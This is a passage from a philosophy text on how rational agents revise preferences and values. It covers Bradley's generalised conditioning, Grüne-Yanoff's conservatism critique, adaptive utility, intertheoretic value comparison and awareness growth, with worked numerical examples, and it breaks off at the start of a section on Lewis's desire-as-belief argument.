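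The choice of definition matters because the rival definition makes the desirability of A given A equal to V(A). Holding conditional desirabilities fixed would then mean holding the desirability of every cell fixed, so no change of value could begin. On Bradley's definition, the desirability of A given A is 0, because A is no news to someone who is already supposing it. Some philosophers find this unnatural, since people can be glad of things they take for granted. In *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, Bradley (2022) replies to critics of his account of conditional desire.

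### New beliefs, old values

Bradley's guiding principle is that when only beliefs change, the cells of the partition should keep their desirabilities relative to one another. If a lecturer would much rather teach advanced decision theory than introductory logic, a rumour about which course the head of department will give her should not change the strength of that preference.

Preferences between other things can still change in two ways. First, new beliefs can alter what a person expects to come with an option. Bradley imagines that a friend who may invite him to lunch always serves either takeaway pizza, which he likes, or homemade lasagne, which he can barely stomach. His wife reminds him that it was lasagne last time, which makes him certain of pizza, so he now hopes for the invitation. Ruth changed her mind about the law firm in the same way when she heard that its lawyers were hardly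 ever in court.

New beliefs can also affect how much a person wants something without changing what she expects to come with it. Bradley's friend sometimes serves lunch outside, which Bradley enjoys unless there is a lot of pollen. Suppose eating outside has a conditional desirability of +2 given a low pollen count and −2 given a high one, and that his credence in a low count is .2. Whether the friend sets the table outside is independent of the pollen count, so the desirability of eating outside is (.2 × 2) + (.8 × −2) = −1.2. If a forecast then raises his credence in a low count to .9, the desirability becomes (.9 × 2) + (.1 × −2) = 1.6. He now wants to eat outside, although he likes fresh air and dislikes sneezing exactly as much as before.

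### New values, old beliefs

Ruth's desirability of 1.8 for the rural post depends on how she feels about a quiet life. Before she decides about the post, her credence that she will have a quiet life is .5. She gives a quiet life a desirability of +2 and its absence −2. She thinks a quiet life is .8 likely if she takes the post. The post has a conditional desirability of +1 given a quiet life, because she would have time for each of her pupils, and −1 given a busy one, because she would have to run every club in the school.

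To find the desirability of the post, we average over the two ways in which it could turn out:

.8 × (1 + 2) + .2 × (−1 − 2) = 1.8.

Now suppose Ruth stops liking quiet. The desirability of a quiet life falls to −1, and that of its absence rises to +1. She has had no news about the school or the village, so none of her credences has changed. We can work out what the post is now worth to her in three steps.

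Jeffrey's averaging formula applies to her new attitudes as it did to her old ones. For any proposition X and any partition,

new V(X) = the sum, over the cells, of new P(the cell given X) × new V(X and the cell).

By the definition of conditional desirability,

new V(X and the cell) = new V(X given the cell) + new V(the cell).

Finally, we assume that Ruth's conditional desirabilities have stayed the same, so that new V(X given the cell) equals old V(X given the cell). Substituting this into the first equation gives Bradley's rule:

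new V(X) = the sum, over the cells, of new P(the cell given X) × [old V(X given the cell) + new V(the cell)].

Bradley calls the method generalised conditioning. It also covers cases where credences in the cells change, and for those it uses Jeffrey's rule to find the new credences. Ruth's credences are the same as before, so the post is now worth

.8 × (1 − 1) + .2 × (−1 + 1) = 0.

She no longer cares whether she takes it.

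We can get the same answer more quickly when no credence has changed, because the desirability of X then changes by the average change in the desirability of the cells, weighted by their probabilities given X. Quiet has fallen by 3 in desirability and its absence has risen by 3, so the post's desirability changes by (.8 × −3) + (.2 × 3) = −1.8. The same calculation works for anything else Ruth has an opinion about.

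| Prospect | P(quiet life given it) | Old desirability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes the post | .8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| She turns it down | .4 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Her brother moves in with his drum kit | .1 | −2.0 | 0.4 |
| She gets a tax refund | .5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

She used to find the drum kit an awful prospect and now finds it mildly attractive. She values the tax refund as much as before, because it makes a quiet life neither more nor less likely. The rule adjusts her other attitudes to a single change of value, each in proportion to how strongly she connects it with quiet.

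The rule requires that the cells' new desirabilities still average 0. Since Ruth gives each cell a credence of .5, she cannot lower quiet to −1 and leave its absence at −2. If she came to like both kinds of life better by the same amount, her desirabilities would not change. Desirability measures how welcome something is compared with what a person already expects, so the theory cannot represent someone becoming more contented with life in general.

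The unchanged conditional desirabilities also help to compare Ruth's old scale of value with her new one. The unit of desirability is arbitrary, so the claim that quiet now matters half as much to her needs something to compare quiet with. Suppose quiet falls only to +1 and its absence rises only to −1, while the post keeps its conditional desirabilities of +1 and −1. Then quiet matters half as much relative to the difference the post would make, and the post is worth 1.2.

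The economist Gary Becker held that we can explain people's behaviour in general without allowing for changes like these, by assuming that their tastes are fixed and universal. Bradley (2008), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, examines this claim by comparing models that differ in what they allow to change. In classical conditioning, all changes of preference come from new information. Jeffrey conditioning also lets prior beliefs change, but keeps fundamental desires fixed. Only generalised conditioning lets those desires change too. Someone who agrees with Becker could reply that Ruth has always wanted peace of mind and now merely doubts that a quiet life would give it to her. It is a further question whether we could ever tell from her preferences which description is right.

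### When rigidity fails for desires

The rule is correct if Ruth's conditional desirabilities have not changed, just as Jeffrey's rule is correct if conditional credences have not changed. Bradley proves that the condition on desirabilities is more demanding, because it implies the condition on credences.

A conditional credence cannot change unless some conditional desirability changes too, as Ruth's case illustrates. Given a quiet life, her credence that she will take the post is .4, and the conditional desirabilities of taking it and turning it down are +1 and −2/3. A quiet life is no news once it is supposed, so the average of these desirabilities, weighted by her credences, must be 0: (.4 × 1) + (.6 × −2/3) = 0. If both desirabilities stay the same, .4 is the only credence that gives this average, so it must stay the same too.

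Bradley argues for rigidity on the grounds that how strongly we believe or want A should not affect how we evaluate other things on the supposition that A is true. He grants that this is not a proof, because the argument cannot guarantee that conditional credences will stay the same. Some ways of learning also have effects beyond what the person learns. Someone can learn the consequences of drinking too much by drinking too much, or learn that there is a poisonous snake in the house by standing on it. Either experience is likely to change many attitudes that a written warning would not have changed.

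Rigidity can also fail when a person has good reasons for changing her mind. Suppose Ruth went off quiet because she realised she wants more company. Part of what she liked about the post, given a quiet life, was spending long evenings alone with her marking. Her reason for going off quiet is therefore also a reason to like the post less given a quiet life. If its conditional desirability given quiet falls from +1 to −1, the post is worth .8 × (−1 − 1) + .2 × (−1 + 1) = −1.6, not 0 as the rule implies, and she should turn it down.

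Ruth could apply the rule to a finer partition that separates a quiet life at the rural school from a quiet life elsewhere. Bradley has argued that every change of preference fits his rule on some partition. But then the rule excludes very little, as with Jeffrey's rule for belief, and she still has to judge which partition contains everything that her change of heart affected. Most people probably find this harder to judge for values than for the colour of a piece of cloth, because a reason to want one thing less is often a reason to want many other things less too.

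She should probably also be less confident that she will take the post, since she now likes it less. If her credence in taking it drops from .25 to .10, her credence in a quiet life drops from .50 to .44. So the claim that no credence has changed is true only of the first stage of her change of mind. Bradley recommends working through such cases in stages, and gives an example that takes several steps.

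Some friends invite him to the seaside. He declines, because they are keen sailors and he would rather stay at home than go sailing. Then he hears on the radio that no boats are launching because of high waves. He would most like a day by the sea with his friends and no sailing, so he considers driving down to join them. But they have probably heard the same news, and without sailing the trip would appeal to them much less. He becomes much less confident that they will go, and he would least like to be there without them, so he stays at home.

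Each step uses one of the rules for updating, but no rule determines how much less confident he should be that his friends will go. Bradley thinks we cannot eliminate this kind of judgement. He regards his rigidity theorem more as an account of where generalised conditioning applies than as a justification of it.

### Three restaurants

Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, argues that Bradley's rule applies too late, after the person has done the difficult part. His example is a diner who prefers an Afghan restaurant to a Bangladeshi one, and the Bangladeshi to a Chinese one. After sampling the Afghan and Chinese menus, she comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. If she kept both of her other preferences, the three would form a cycle, so she has to give up at least one of those two. Three rankings without ties are compatible with her new preference.

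| New ranking, best first | Old preferences reversed |
|---|---|
| Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan | 2 |
| Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi | 2 |
| Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan | 3 |

Bradley's rule does not help her choose, because the restaurants are the cells of the partition. She has to supply their new desirabilities before she can apply the rule.

Grüne-Yanoff prefers a model by the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. It extends the AGM approach to belief, named after the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, to preferences. AGM represents a state of mind by a set of sentences instead of numbers. Hansson represents the diner's state of mind by a list of comparisons between pairs of restaurants. When she adopts a new preference, she chooses a consistent list that includes it and differs as little as possible from her old list. She can also mark some comparisons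 as ones to change last. Without such marks, the model rules out the bottom row of the table because it reverses a preference unnecessarily, but allows either of the other two rows.

This rests on a principle of conservatism, that people should keep their preferences unless consistency or a better reason requires a change. Grüne-Yanoff gives three arguments for it. First, it takes effort to work out a new set of preferences, and even more to get rid of old ones such as cravings. Second, a preference may result from reasoning that the person has since forgotten. Third, people rely on stable preferences to make long-term plans and to remain recognisably themselves.

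He makes four criticisms of Bradley's model. It is unrealistic, because people often start by changing their minds about a single pair of options rather than re-evaluating a whole partition. It neglects an important mechanism of change, in which reversing one preference forces others to change. It ignores relevant information in the person's existing preferences, including which rankings are most similar to the old one and which comparisons she has never made. Finally, Bradley's model may give bad advice if we add a measure of similarity to it.

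Suppose two diners both prefer Afghan to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese. Anna also prefers Afghan to Chinese, but Ben has never compared those two. Both come to prefer Chinese to Bangladeshi, and later Bangladeshi to Afghan. Ben can adopt the second change because it doesn't conflict with his other preferences. Anna now prefers Bangladeshi to Afghan, Afghan to Chinese and Chinese to Bangladeshi, so she has to drop one of her earlier preferences. A desirability function gives each restaurant a number, so it implies a comparison between Afghan and Chinese for Ben even though he has never made one.

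For the criticism about similarity, Grüne-Yanoff tries two measures that one could add to Bradley's model. The first counts how many options receive a new desirability. The second, which Bradley suggested to him, adds up the sizes of the changes. Suppose the original diner also has a Danish restaurant at the bottom of her list. She can accommodate her new preference for Chinese over Afghan by moving Afghan to just below Chinese, which reverses two comparisons, or to the very bottom, which reverses three. By the first measure, these moves are equally conservative, since each moves only the Afghan restaurant. The second measure correctly counts the longer move as more drastic. But it gives the same score to swapping Afghan and Chinese as to moving Afghan to just below Chinese, although the swap reverses three comparisons. Grüne-Yanoff concludes that counting reversed comparisons, as Hansson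 does, fits the case for conservatism better.

### What Bradley can answer

Bradley could reply that the diner usually knows more than that she now prefers Chinese food to Afghan. If the Chinese food was superb, she has reason to move the Chinese restaurant up, perhaps to the top. If the Afghan food was disappointing, she has reason to move the Afghan restaurant down. Hansson's model cannot determine which of these two rankings to adopt, but the new desirabilities that Bradley asks her for would.

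Grüne-Yanoff admits that Hansson's model has trouble with reasons of this kind. He imagines that the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef. If the diner now likes the Afghan restaurant less because of that style of cooking, she has reason to like the Bangladeshi one less too. He thinks this supports the ranking Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan. But a reason that counts equally against both restaurants gives her no reason to reverse her preference between them, so Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi seems better. Bradley's rule can produce this ranking if she partitions meals by whether they are cooked in that style. When she lowers the desirability of meals in that style, both restaurants fall by the same amount, and if they fall far enough, the Chinese restaurant ranks first.

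The complaint that the model is unrealistic is harder to answer. Grüne-Yanoff's favourite lunch place has 23 items on its menu, and someone who notices that she has changed her mind about two of them will not want to re-evaluate the other 21. It seems sensible for her to leave the rest alone until she has a reason not to. Bradley could accept this as practical advice, since it is compatible with his rule, but it doesn't follow from the rule.

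Bradley has largely agreed that the standard model is inadequate for missing comparisons. In *Revising incomplete attitudes*, Bradley (2009) uses a set of pairs of probability and desirability functions to represent a person who has not made up her mind. If the pairs rank two options differently, she has no settled preference between them. In *Changing Your Mind*, a chapter of his book *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley (2017) says that the classical Bayesian models can fully handle only how a person revises opinions she already has. He borrows ideas from the AGM approach and from Hansson to model how someone forms a new opinion, withdraws an old one or suspends judgement.

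This does not quite cover Ben, because every desirability function that ranks Afghan above Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi above Chinese also ranks Afghan above Chinese. A set of such functions therefore still gives him a preference he has never formed. Bradley could say that Ben is committed to that preference even if he has never thought about it. But Grüne-Yanoff's argument is about what a person loses by giving up preferences, and Ben loses nothing by giving up one he never formed.

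The criticism about similarity measures applies least to Bradley's rule, which doesn't use one. Conservatism and conditioning also don't always conflict. According to *Bayesian update rules and minimal-change preference revision*, a more recent paper inspired by AGM, making the smallest suitable change to a person's preferences can give the same result as Bayesian conditioning when her credences are precise and certain other conditions hold. A companion paper, *Preference revision and Bayesian updating*, compares the two approaches when the input is that some event has occurred, and lets the person treat her more trusted preferences as fixed points. However, the diner's case began with a change of taste, not with news of an event.

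Neither model tells Ruth whether to stop liking quiet, and Bradley does not claim that his does. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, a draft of the book he published two years later, says that his principles require only consistency, because "rationality alone cannot decide for us what to think or to do".

He also takes seriously the complaint that this demands too little. In *The Learning Agent*, another chapter of the book, Bradley (2017) notes that a person with consistent attitudes may still be unresponsive to what is true or valuable. For belief, he looks for an answer in the idea that people should respond properly to their evidence. He extends this to all attitudes by asking that they reflect what a person has learned from experience. For Ruth, it might matter whether she stopped liking quiet after a lonely winter in the country or because a hypnotist told her to.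 The winter might have taught her something about a quiet life, but if it left her with the same credences and new desirabilities as the hypnotist would have, Bradley's rule reduces the value of the post from 1.8 to 0 in both cases.

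## Probabilities over hypotheses about value

Bradley's rule adjusts the rest of Ruth's attitudes after she stops liking quiet, but it takes that first change as given. Another approach treats the first change as a change of belief. Ruth assigns credences to several hypotheses about value and revises those credences much as the shopkeeper revised his about the colour of the cloth.

### Winning or explaining

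Suppose that Ruth, before her summer at the law firm, considers two hypotheses about what she values in her work. Hypothesis 1 is that she values winning, and hypothesis 2 is that she values explaining things. For each hypothesis, she scores each career by how good it would be for her if that hypothesis were true.

| Value hypothesis | Teaching | Law | Credence before the summer | Credence after |
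|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: winning | 2 | 6 | .7 | .4 |
| 2: explaining | 10 | 4 | .3 | .6 |

The expected value of a career is the average of its scores, weighted by her credences in the hypotheses. Before the summer, teaching is worth (.7 × 2) + (.3 × 10) = 4.4 and law is worth (.7 × 6) + (.3 × 4) = 5.4, so she goes to the firm.

The summer's work doesn't excite her. As with the Shakespeare recording, she can't state what about the work had this effect, so she has no proposition to conditionalize on. But her credences in the two hypotheses are now .4 and .6. She can apply Jeffrey's rule with the hypotheses as the cells, provided the summer taught her nothing about how good each career would be if a given hypothesis were true. Teaching is now worth (.4 × 2) + (.6 × 10) = 6.8 and law (.4 × 6) + (.6 × 4) = 4.8. Her preference has reversed, although every score is the same as before.

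This method differs from acting on whichever hypothesis is more probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with Frank Jackson's case of a doctor, Jill, who can treat a skin complaint with one of three drugs. Drug A will relieve it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but she can't tell which is which. She should prescribe A, although she is certain that it is not the best drug. Similarly, if lecturing in law scored 5 on hypothesis 1 and 9 on hypothesis 2, it would be worth 6.2 to Ruth before the summer, which is more than either of her other options, although it would not be the best career on either hypothesis.

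### Adaptive utility

The economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a theory of this kind in 1975 and called it adaptive utility. They wanted to model someone who learns about her own utility function from the difference between how much she expected to enjoy something and how much she did enjoy it. They quoted Herbert Simon's remark that an organism doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese.

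Houlding (2008) makes the theory more exact in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*. A person's "state of mind" determines her true preferences, but she may not know which state she is in. Each possible state of mind has an ordinary utility function. The adaptive utility of an option is its expected utility over the possible states of mind, and she updates her credences in them by Bayes' theorem.

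In his simplest example, a woman who has eaten many apples but never a banana is choosing a piece of fruit for lunch. Suppose an apple is worth 5 to her, and she thinks a banana is equally likely to be worth 8 or 1. If she will choose only once, she should take the apple, because the banana's expected value is 4.5. A theory that ignored her uncertainty and gave the banana a value of 4.5 would lead to the same choice.

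The theories differ if she will choose again tomorrow. Eating an apple on both days is worth 10. If she tries the banana today, tomorrow she can have another banana or go back to apples, depending on whether she liked it. Tomorrow's lunch is then worth 8 or 5, which averages 6.5. Adding the 4.5 she expects from today's banana gives 11 for the two days, so she should try the banana even though she expects to enjoy it less than an apple. *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot, 1987) describes such exploration as an investment that yields information.

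Houlding reports some evidence that people do this. Erdem and Keane studied three years of liquid detergent purchases by American households. A model in which shoppers tried new brands partly to learn about them fitted the data slightly better than one in which they always bought what seemed best at the time. But the shoppers in the model were uncertain about the brands' attributes, such as how well a detergent prevents colours from fading, and someone can learn about those without learning anything about how much she cares about bright colours. The banana example is ambiguous in the same way, since the woman may find out what bananas taste like or what tastes she likes.

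True preferences never change in this theory. Houlding therefore rejects some of Cyert and DeGroot's uses of it. They thought it could explain fads, because customers who try a product revise their beliefs about how much they like it. Houlding thinks it more likely that the customers' utilities have changed. Cyert and DeGroot also described a house seller who no longer wants to sell at her asking price once somebody offers it. To explain this as learning, we would have to suppose that she discovers something about her preferences merely by receiving an offer.

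Other proposals model a person whose preferences do change. Houlding describes one by Hans Witsenhausen, in which the person always acts as if her current preferences were permanent and reconsiders them at each new decision. She doesn't have to predict her future preferences, but she may make commitments that are hard to undo. In *"Bayes' Theorem" for Utility*, Tesfatsion proposes an analogue of Bayes' theorem that updates a person's evaluation of her options directly with new utility assessments, so she doesn't need updated probabilities.

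### Credences in moral theories

Ruth's two hypotheses are about herself, but philosophers have also applied the method to hypotheses about what is valuable or right, such as utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total well-being. This raises a technical problem. Philosophers often represent a proposition by the set of possible worlds in which it is true. But if utilitarianism is true at all, it is plausibly true in every possible world, like a truth of arithmetic. It would then correspond either to the set of all worlds, with probability 1, or to the empty set, with probability 0.

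Vallinder (2018), in *Bayesian Variations*, avoids this by representing a moral claim as the set of moral theories on which it is true. "Lying is always wrong" is the set of all theories that forbid every lie. He borrows Franz Dietrich and Christian List's account of moral theories, on which a theory picks out the properties that matter in each situation and ranks sets of them. The simplest utilitarian theory, for example, picks out only amounts of pleasure and ranks larger amounts above smaller ones.

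Vallinder asks whether the standard arguments that credences should obey the laws of probability also work for moral claims. He concludes that they largely do, assuming moral claims can be true or false. People who deny that assumption think "stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval, and they have trouble accounting for moral uncertainty. The philosopher Michael Smith pointed out that a moral judgement can vary in three ways. Someone can think murder much worse than theft, be more confident that murder is wrong than that abortion is, and be more likely to change her mind about one than the other. Value hypotheses can represent these as differences in the scores, in the credences, and in how readily the credences would shift. Disapproval seems to vary in only two ways, its strength and how long it lasts.

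Vallinder mentions more sophisticated versions of the view that may do better. A further question is whether a desire could itself be a credence about what is good. David Lewis argued that this is impossible.

### The problem of common units

Ruth's switch to teaching depends on an assumption about the scores. Suppose we divide the scores on hypothesis 2 by four, so that teaching gets 2.5 and law gets 1. The new scores represent the same values, because the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary. Teaching is still better than law, and every gamble keeps its rank. But with Ruth's new credences, teaching is worth (.4 × 2) + (.6 × 2.5) = 2.3 and law is worth (.4 × 6) + (.6 × 1) = 3.0, so law again has the higher expected value.

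On the original scores, Ruth should choose teaching if her credence in hypothesis 1 is below .6. On the rescaled scores, her credence would have to be below about .27. Changing the zero point would not affect her choice, because adding 100 to both scores on hypothesis 2 would raise the expected value of both careers by the same amount.

Economists face the same problem when they compare the strength of different people's preferences. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* points out that utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that Alice's preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as Bob's for beer over vodka. Vallinder notes that even similar moral theories can be hard to compare. Prioritarians differ from utilitarians in giving extra weight to benefits for the badly off, but neither theory seems to determine how the value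 of such a benefit for a prioritarian compares with the value of an equal benefit for a utilitarian.

The simplest proposal gives the best option on each hypothesis a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0. Houlding discusses a version by Craig Boutilier, which applies only if the best outcome is the same on every hypothesis, and so is the worst. It doesn't apply to Ruth's case, because teaching is the best career on one hypothesis and the worst on the other.

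Without Boutilier's restriction, the method assigns 1 to the career Ruth prefers under each hypothesis and 0 to the other. She should then choose the career she prefers under the more probable hypothesis. So with only two options, how much is at stake under each hypothesis doesn't affect the choice, although accounting for the stakes was a main reason for using expected value.

It also makes her choice depend on options she would never take. Suppose she adds debt collecting to her list, with a score of 3 on hypothesis 1 and −10 on hypothesis 2. The scores on hypothesis 2 now run from −10 to 10. Rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 gives teaching 1 and law .7. With credences of .4 and .6, law is worth (.4 × 1) + (.6 × .7) = .82 and teaching is worth .60, so she chooses law. Without debt collecting on the list, teaching would still be worth .60 but law only .40, so she would choose teaching.

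*Statistical normalization methods* argues for equalizing the variance of the scores, which measures how widely they spread around their average, because this gives each theory an "equal say". Suppose Ruth is considering ten jobs. One hypothesis gives one job a score of 1 and the other nine 0, while a second gives five jobs 1 and five 0. The standard deviations are .3 and .5, so equalizing the variance multiplies the scores on the first hypothesis by 5/3 relative to the second. A hypothesis on which only one job is any good therefore counts for more than it would if we only equalized the range. But the variance also depends on the list of options, and Ruth again chooses law when debt collecting is added.

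*Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* describes another variant, which equalizes the gap between the best option and the average one. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* also discusses treating the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. In a Nash bargain, the parties choose the option with the largest product of their gains over what each would get if the talks failed. Dividing one party's scores by four divides every product by four, so the ranking stays the same. But Ruth would have to decide what counts as a failure of talks between two hypotheses about herself. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* also reports that an attempt to find a principled way of scaling each hypothesis separately failed in a certain sense.

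Houlding prefers to ask the person. On the original scores, the best combination for Ruth is being a teacher who values explaining (10), and the worst is being a teacher who values winning (2). Being a lawyer who values winning scores 6, halfway between them. So if the scores are in common units, Ruth should be indifferent between that combination and an even chance of the best and worst. Being a lawyer who values explaining scores 4, so it should be as good as a 1/4 chance of the best and a 3/4 chance of the worst.

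This gives the units a meaning and doesn't depend on the rest of the list. But nobody can play these gambles, as Houlding acknowledges, since Ruth cannot choose what she values. It is also unclear which values she should use to answer. If she values winning, she may well feel that a teacher who loves explaining is missing something.

In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney (2017) bases the comparison on the content of the theories, including the deeper claims that justify their judgements of value. For example, if Ruth's hypotheses agree, for the same reasons, about how bad a year of chronic pain would be, and disagree only about work, she could use the badness of that pain as a common unit. This kind of comparison seems better motivated than the statistical ones, but two hypotheses may have too little in common to allow it. Vallinder thinks it implausible that such comparisons are always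 possible. If they are not, Ruth could have perfectly good credences in both hypotheses and still have no expected values to rank her options by.

### What counts as evidence about value

Ruth's summer at the firm lowered her credence in hypothesis 1 from .7 to .4, and we can ask whether it should have. Suppose she can describe her experience after all and learns for certain that she was bored. If she thought boredom had a probability of .2 on hypothesis 1 and .7 on hypothesis 2, conditionalizing multiplies her odds of 7:3 by 2:7, which gives 2:3, or credences of .4 and .6. But if she had been sleeping badly, she might have been bored whatever she valued, so her credences should barely change. Lack of sleep undercuts her boredom as evidence, just as a tinted light undercuts the look of the jelly bean.

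Vallinder gives a similar account of guilt. Someone who thinks guilt is a sign of wrongdoing should become more confident that she acted wrongly when she notices she feels guilty. She should not if she believes guilt merely makes people obedient, or if she already knew she would feel it, because she has learned nothing new. He suggests that Jeffrey's rule is a natural way to handle mixed emotions and conflicting testimony.

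Other people's assertions can also be evidence. Someone's assertion supports a moral claim if the claim is more probable given that they assert it than it was before. If someone you trust says that it is wrong to divert a runaway trolley towards one person to save five, you should become less confident in utilitarianism. It is harder to justify adopting another person's moral credences outright, as people do with a weather forecaster's, because we can check a forecaster's record against the weather but have little to check a supposed moral expert's record against.

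History may offer a little evidence about which moral theory is right. Vallinder points out that the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham supported equal rights for women and the decriminalization of homosexual acts when few others did, while Immanuel Kant condemned homosexuality and held that it was permissible to kill children born outside marriage. Most people today agree with Bentham on these questions, which might count in favour of utilitarianism. But Vallinder cautions that the examples may be selective, and that the two men may have differed more in temperament than in the quality of their theories. The test also relies on present-day moral opinion, so someone who thinks that opinion has got worse since the eighteenth century would count the same examples against utilitarianism.

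Choices are weaker evidence of a person's values than they seem. Ruth might cite her choice to study law as evidence that she values winning. But if she chose law because she was already .7 confident that she values winning, counting the choice as further support would be like counting a second look at the cloth in the same light as new evidence. A choice is more informative if it surprises her, as when she notices that she has spent every lunch hour explaining cases to the office junior. She also decides which experiences to have, so she can influence what she comes to believe about her values.

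All this evidence is uncertain, and so is our understanding of how to interpret it. *Learning Normativity*, Demski's 2020 research agenda for AI systems that learn from people, starts from this uncertainty. His main example is how children learn a language. Adults make mistakes, rules of grammar have exceptions and dictionaries contain misprints, yet children learn to distinguish correct usage from errors. Demski wanted an AI system to learn in this way what it should do, how to interpret feedback and how to learn, while treating feedback at each of these levels as open to correction.

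Ruth's boredom might be feedback about her career, and a friend's remark that everyone is bored in August would be feedback about that boredom. She may also have reasons to discount what this friend says. We can represent each level by adding hypotheses about reliability, as we did for the tinted light, but each addition multiplies the number of combinations. Demski set out requirements for such a system but did not claim to have met them all. Vallinder notes a related regress, in which someone who is uncertain about moral theories may also be uncertain about how to act under that uncertainty, and then about how to settle that question.

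### Discovery or change

John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2024 that people do learn about their values in this way, with feelings of reward as the evidence. Their example is escamoles, a Mexican dish of ant larvae. Someone might feel disgusted at the thought of eating them, but reflect that people have a built-in aversion to putting insects in their mouths. This aversion would explain the disgust whether or not she has anything against escamoles, so the disgust is weak evidence about her values. When a reader asked whether desires converge on something called our values, Wentworth said that he and Lorell claimed only that the brain models the world as if its values existed.

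One critic replied that if you try something you expected to enjoy and are disappointed, you learn about the thing, not about your values. If you come to like escamoles, it makes little sense to ask whether you always liked them. And if you turn away from something you valued as a teenager, your values have changed, just as wine becomes something different in the barrel.

Elsewhere in the same discussion, Wentworth compared values to a computer-generated apple on a television screen. No real apple exists, but viewers can still learn about the one on the screen and predict that a spot on its skin will stay there. They will conclude that the television is faulty if half the screen turns blue, but if the apple gradually becomes a different one, they will say that the apple has changed. Similarly, he allowed that someone's values can change with age or pregnancy, when one set of values no longer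 gives the simplest account of her feelings of reward.

The analogy helps us understand how someone could treat her feelings as evidence without there being a separate object behind them. But another reader pointed out that nothing then determines which feelings are faulty. If a man who loves singing finds it meaningless when he is ill, we could say that illness has distorted his feelings, or that he values singing only when he is well. Both descriptions fit everything he has ever felt, and there is no separate object to check, as there would be with a real apple.

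Ruth might have valued winning at twenty and stopped by thirty. If hypothesis 1 is just that she values winning, her credence in it can't represent this history. She needs separate hypotheses about her values at each age. Boredom at thirty could then make her confident that she no longer values winning, while hardly affecting her opinion about what she valued at twenty. The method can then track a change in her values, but the rules for updating her credences don't apply to the change itself.

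### Values nobody has thought of

Ruth's credences in the two hypotheses add up to 1, so any third hypothesis on her list would have a credence of zero. Neither conditionalization nor Jeffrey's rule can raise a credence from zero, so no experience could lead her to a value she had ruled out.

In *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, Pettigrew (2022) considers people who have never thought of a possibility. They have no credence in it, which is different from ruling it out with a credence of zero. They can become aware of new possibilities in two ways. In refinement, someone divides a possibility she already had in mind, as when Ruth realizes that valuing explanation could mean enjoying her own clarity or enjoying other people's understanding. In expansion, she adds a possibility that was not covered before. Suppose a lawyer at the firm talks about standing by people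 in trouble, whether or not they are in the right, and Ruth thinks for the first time that this might be what she cares about.

One suggestion is that she should have kept some credence in reserve for "something else". Some philosophers object that nobody can sensibly give a probability to a proposition they don't understand. Value hypotheses raise a further difficulty, because she would also need to score teaching and law on the hypothesis that she values something she has never conceived of.

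The best-known rule for awareness growth is Reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed. Under this rule, if Ruth has learned only that there is a further possibility, the ratios between her old credences should stay the same. Her credences in hypotheses 1 and 2 were .4 and .6, so they should remain in the ratio 2:3. But the rule doesn't determine how much credence the new hypothesis should get. Suppose that on hypothesis 3 teaching scores 3 and law scores 9, in the same units as before.

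| Credence in hypothesis 3 | Credences in 1 and 2 | Teaching | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| .1 | .36 and .54 | 6.42 | 5.22 |
| .5 | .20 and .30 | 4.90 | 6.90 |

So her choice of career depends on a number that the rule leaves open.

The ratios can also reasonably change. Vallinder cites an example from Orri Stefánsson and Katie Steele. You see your partner, who said she was working late, go into your best friend's house, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Then someone suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for you. This should reduce your credence in an affair by a larger proportion than your credence that your partner is overworked, because the party also explains the evidence for the affair. Ruth's case could be similar. If she had taken her lunch hours with the struggling office junior as a sign that she values explaining, hypothesis 2 should lose a larger share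 of its probability than hypothesis 1, because hypothesis 3 explains those lunch hours equally well.

Pettigrew argues that the ratios between credences can change even in cases of refinement. Suppose you know nothing about your friend Jan's politics and give a credence of 1/3 to each of liberal, centrist and conservative. You then discover that there are two kinds of liberal. You might reasonably give 1/4 to each of the four positions, because that is what you would have done if you had known about them from the start. Your credence that Jan is a liberal then rises to 1/2, although you have learned nothing about Jan.

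He also examines what six arguments for conditionalization imply about awareness growth. They all support the same rule for new evidence, but when awareness grows, some place no constraint on the new credences, some place a modest one, and some place one he considers implausibly strict. He concludes that rationality constrains our response to new possibilities much less than our response to new evidence.

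Vallinder thinks this matters especially in ethics, where arguments often work by presenting something new. His example is Judith Jarvis Thomson's story of a person who wakes up connected to an unconscious violinist, who needs to use her kidneys for nine months to survive. Someone who has never heard the story has no prior credence that the person would be obliged to stay connected.

The same is true of general principles. People often start with judgements about particular cases, look for a principle that explains them, and then revise the judgements or the principle until they fit together. Philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium. Vallinder models the process in two steps. When a person first thinks of a principle, she keeps her credences in the particular judgements unchanged, because the principle is supposed to explain those judgements. On reflection, she may then revise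 them, perhaps by Jeffrey's rule. But nothing determines how much credence she should give the principle in the first step. Two people who begin with identical credences and think of the same principle can therefore end up with very different moral views without either making a mistake.

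## Lewis's argument that desires are not beliefs about goodness

Ruth's model separates her credences in hypotheses about value from the score each career gets on each hypothesis. On a simpler view, wanting something just is believing it to be good. A change in her values would then be a change in her beliefs, and the rules for updating credences would already cover it. David Lewis argued in *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted 1999) and *Desire as belief II* (1996, reprinted 1999) that this view conflicts with those rules.

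### The thesis

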